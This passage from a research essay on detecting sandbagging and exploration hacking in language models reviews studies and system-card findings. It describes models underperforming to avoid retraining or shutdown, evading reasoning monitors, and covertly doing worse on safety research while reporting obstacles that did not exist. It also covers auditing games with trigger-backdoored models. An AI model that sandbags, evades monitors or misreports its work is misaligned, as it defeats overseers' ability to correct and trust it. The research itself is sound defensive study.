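The last two rows are directly relevant to the choice between debate and a single judge. For a fair test, some critics should get the same instruction about geometry as the proposer, because in self-play one model plays both roles and the critic would share any real secret. The experiment would have 12 conditions, combining two levels of coverage, two kinds of instruction and three arrangements (no critic, an ordinary critic, and a critic that shares the instruction). With three random seeds per condition,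 that makes 36 runs.

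## How to tell whether a model is holding back

In the experiments so far, researchers knew what their models were hiding because they had planted it. A developer with an ordinary model has to find out whether it is hiding anything.

### What models do when they learn they are in training

Jang and colleagues looked for deliberate underperformance in models that had not been trained to do it. They asked the models biology questions that test for dangerous knowledge, and varied how much each model knew about its situation. In the simplest version, the model learned from the system prompt only that it was in reinforcement learning. In the most detailed version, it also read that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining, and it received a plan for underperforming.

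Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged from each response and its reasoning whether the tested model had underperformed on purpose and, if so, why.

Models that knew only that they were in training rarely underperformed to avoid being updated. They mostly answered honestly or withheld answers for safety reasons. With the fullest prompt, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, most of the models that underperformed did so mainly for safety reasons.

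In a second experiment, 12 models received a neutral prompt and could find the information in files. Each model had 20 trials with each set of files.

| Information in the files | Responses classed as underperforming to avoid training |
|---|---|
| Least | 17.9% |
| Some | 18.8% |
| Most | 23.3% |

With 240 responses per row, these percentages correspond to 43, 45 and 56 responses. The top and bottom rows differ by 13 responses, which could be due to chance. But even the lowest rate is more than one response in six, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Jang and colleagues' plain-language summary that current models don't pursue this behaviour on their own.

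Training would probably eliminate holding back at that rate. If a model held back at random in 17.9% of its attempts, it would hold back in all eight attempts in a group only about once in a million groups, so training would have plenty of good answers to reinforce. But 17.9% is an average, the rate varied widely between models, and the audit involved no training. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform, some kept doing so through further reinforcement learning, though finer-grained rewards made this harder.

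The classifier's labels depend on what a model writes before it answers. If a model writes that it will answer wrongly to protect its weights, and its accuracy then drops, that is good evidence of a deliberate choice. But a model can write about its training and then make an ordinary mistake. Jang and colleagues found that many models reasoned about training without acting on it. A model that underperforms without writing down a reason will look honest but wrong. The true rate of holding back could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

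### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of how well a current model can hide underperformance. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made little difference in this test. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors, with or without instructions to evade it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

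These results concern what Astra can do when told to. Without such instructions, it rarely misbehaved in tests. UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

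In November, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on safety research without being told to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the findings. Researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol had shown no gap.

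In most of the sessions that first raised concern, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He suggested that the model might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

This is the best evidence so far that a current model can quietly underperform without being trained or instructed to. It doesn't show that Astra wanted to influence its training. But a critic might likewise raise fewer objections on a subject it found dubious, and the judge would be as badly informed as if the critic had meant to influence training.

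Earlier models sometimes refused outright. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, but two Claude models often declined to do the work. Developers can at least see that there is a problem when a model refuses openly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training a model not to refuse could teach it to underperform covertly instead. Astra rarely refused in UK AISI's tests, which fits that pattern but doesn't establish the cause.

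Anthropic reported in 2026 that its monitoring had found no sandbagging in another recent model, Mythos 5.1. Given OpenAI's results, such a report is reassuring only if the same monitors have caught capable models that were sandbagging on purpose.

The newest of these system cards, also from November, is for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.

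### Monitors and their false alarms

Jang and colleagues had more success with monitors. They compared their fine-tuned models with smaller, honest models of similar accuracy. Monitors that read the reasoning reliably told the two groups apart, which isn't surprising because the fine-tuned models wrote down their intention to underperform. A monitor given only the final code and a short justification also did well, even with minimal guidance on what to look for.

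Astra is a harder case because it has more control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI gave models rules for how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Monitors still work well when the hidden task requires a lot of reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while programming, a monitor that could see everything always noticed. But a model may need hardly any written reasoning to leave out an argument it already knows.

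False alarms are also a problem when holding back is rare. Suppose that 1% of responses hold something back, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 responses, it will flag 90 that hold something back and 495 that don't, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. The developers would then need some other way to tell which of the 585 flagged responses hold something back.

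Asking the model directly can also produce false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models gave none.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used a different test, which doesn't rely on the model's reasoning. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and measured its accuracy as the numbers grew larger. This noise normally damages a model. But if the model is holding back, the noise may disrupt that behavior before it destroys the ability, so accuracy rises for a while.

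They summarised each test with the ratio

$$\xi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy at any noise level. An honest model should have a ratio close to 1. It will often be slightly higher, because $m$ is the best of many noisy attempts and some of them will be lucky.

The test compared models with and without instructions to underperform. The ratio was higher with the instructions in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. On questions about dangerous knowledge, Mistral 7B had a ratio of 2.48 with the instructions and 1.05 without them. Llama 3 8B's ratios were much closer, at 1.18 and 1.07.

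Tice and colleagues caution that underperformance may be harder to disrupt with noise when it arises during a model's main training than when the model is instructed to underperform. They also expected noise to have a weaker effect on difficult tasks, where it could damage the model's ability sooner.

Jang and colleagues later found a similar temporary improvement on programming tasks, but they added noise only to a small set of extra weights used for fine-tuning. They already knew which weights made the model hold back, which a developer with an ordinary model wouldn't know.

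The method is less promising for finding a withheld argument. Noise can raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test just by stopping the model from avoiding the right answer, but it would reveal a hidden objection only if it led the model to write that particular objection.

### Comparing related tasks

A model that writes excellent code but fails at closely related security work may be holding back, but models are often uneven for innocent reasons. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a small Llama model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, a surprisingly good result compared with much larger models. An investigator who assumed that larger models should always do better would have wrongly suspected the larger ones of holding back.

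Comparisons are more convincing when the task stays the same and only its description changes, as in OpenAI's test of Astra. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar idea to test whether a model is willing to sandbag. The questions are harmless data-analysis problems, but evaluators tell the model that a high score indicates an ability to falsify research and will lead to the removal of that ability. Because the questions are harmless, evaluators can also measure the model's normal accuracy on them.

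Developers could test a critic by showing it the same flawed plan under two descriptions of the plan's purpose and counting its valid objections each time. This could reveal that the critic treats some purposes differently, but it wouldn't reveal an objection that the critic withholds under both descriptions.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested several detection methods in a contest between a red team and a team of investigators. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one task unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

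The blue team didn't know which models were sandbagging. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. To get a model right, the team had to give at least a 90% probability of sandbagging if the model was underperforming and at most 50% if it was honest.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training access | With training access |
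|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforming on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it could train them. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. In the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two underperforming models.

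Cedar's transcripts didn't look suspicious because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes resembled that model's genuine mistakes. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar problems elsewhere, with probes performing differently on different models and generalizing poorly between kinds of deception.

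Training was the most useful method. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant task restored both underperforming models to full performance. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try it on Oak's weak task, where later analysis suggests it would have worked.

However, the honest models sometimes improved after a demonstration too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Developers who only want to restore the ability can give every model the demonstrations without deciding which models are suspicious, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. The demonstrations have to come from the task on which a model may be holding back, because examples from tasks on which the models already performed normally didn't help.

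The game involved only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one blue team, which is too small a sample to estimate how often these methods work. It was also easier in one way than looking for a hidden argument, because every task had a known answer and the blue team could see whether a model's score went up.

### Proposals for an exploration guarantee

Developers may be able to show that a model has little reward left to gain, even if they haven't first caught it holding back. The debate safety case needs this evidence, which it calls an exploration guarantee. Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for obtaining one, and strongly expect that it will require new methods of examining a model's internals.

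| Proposal | Usable with a single judge? | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the gains from further exploration | Yes | Open research problem |
| Sample many answers from a trusted model | Yes | Open research problem, though Arcadia Alignment used such sampling to imitate debate training |
| Explain why training levelled off | Yes | Still a proposal |
| Look for training data that would have an unusually large effect | Yes | Still a proposal, though the single demonstrations in the auditing game are a crude relative |
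| Study models trained to hold back | Yes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Retrain one debater against a fixed opponent | No | Open research problem, though Brown and colleagues' critic experiment comes close |

The open problems in the table are from UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda for outside researchers.

An *exploration predictor* would be a separate model that estimates how much more reward a policy could earn by trying new strategies. Developers might train it on records of earlier runs to learn which policies later improved and by how much. This assumes that the earlier policies eventually found the better strategies they had been missing. If they all withheld the same kind of argument throughout training, the predictor would learn to predict no further improvement even when a policy was still withholding it.

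Samples from a trusted model would set a minimum standard for the policy being trained. Suppose a weaker but trusted critic finds a certain flaw in 2% of its attempts. The probability that it finds the flaw at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If a stronger critic still never mentions that flaw after long training, developers should investigate why.

This method assumes that the trusted model isn't holding back too, and that the judge can pick out its best attempt. A larger sample contains more arguments that might fool the judge, which would make the standard too high. The method also can't reveal an objection that only the stronger model can find.

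Another proposal is to use a formal explanation of the model's internals to find out why its reward stopped rising. The debaters might have reached an equilibrium, or they might have stopped exploring. This would answer the developers' question most directly, but it assumes that researchers can produce such an explanation for a large model, and that the explanation covers whatever makes the model hold back its arguments.

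*Perturbation analysis* would estimate how the trained model would respond to small changes in its training data. If a little extra data would raise its reward far more than expected, the model may already have the ability and be suppressing it. This assumes that the developers consider data close enough to the hidden argument, and that only a suppressed ability would produce such a large response. The false alarms in the auditing game are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

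Developers could also argue from experiments on models trained to hold back, such as those by Jang, Ryd, Brown and their colleagues. A training method that reliably stops many such models from holding back may also work on a model that does so for its own reasons. This reasoning depends on artificial habits being at least as hard to remove as natural ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a hidden trigger, like theirs, may be easier to fix than models that hold back because of their own goals.

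### Retraining one debater against the other

Only one of the proposals needs an opponent. Developers would freeze one debater, A, and keep training the other, B, to beat it. If A's reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that A wasn't exploration hacking, because a debater that holds back should leave openings for its opponent to exploit.

The earlier example, in which two debaters can each point out the other's flaw or stay silent, shows what this test would detect. The table gives A's reward before and after each kind of retraining, assuming the retraining finds the best reply.

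| Before retraining | A's reward | After retraining B against a frozen A | After retraining A against a frozen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A silent, B speaks up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both speak up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both are silent, the test works well, because B learns to speak up and A's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But if B is already speaking up, A's reward can't fall any further, so A passes the test while giving up 0.4 in every debate. To catch that, developers would also have to retrain A against a frozen B and see whether A's reward rises. Only the pair in which both speak up passes both tests, because it is the only equilibrium.

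With a single judge, developers can train the policy further and see whether its reward rises, but the result depends on whether that same policy explores. In debate, they can have a different model look for debater A's weaknesses, and that model may not have the same reasons to hold back. Debate has this advantage even if its ordinary training is no better at drawing out hidden arguments.

The advantage disappears if B is a copy of A that would hide the same things, because A's reward would then stay the same. Developers could use an unrelated model as B or first train B on demonstrations of good objections. But if B is much less capable than A, it may miss the flaw even if it holds nothing back.

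A fall in A's reward can also be misleading. Wells and colleagues trained critics that won more debates by denouncing correct solutions, and a retrained B could learn to do the same. A might also have ordinary weaknesses that it would fix if it could. Developers would need to read B's new arguments to see whether B had found a real flaw.

The retraining may also take a long time. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with a scripted proposer, the critic was still improving when the run ended, even with a perfect judge. A developer who stopped such a run early could badly underestimate how much more the critic would have improved.

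Rare objections are even harder to detect. If the hidden objection matters in only one debate in 1,000, developers would need about 1.6 million debates just to make the random variation in A's average reward as small as the fall they are trying to detect.
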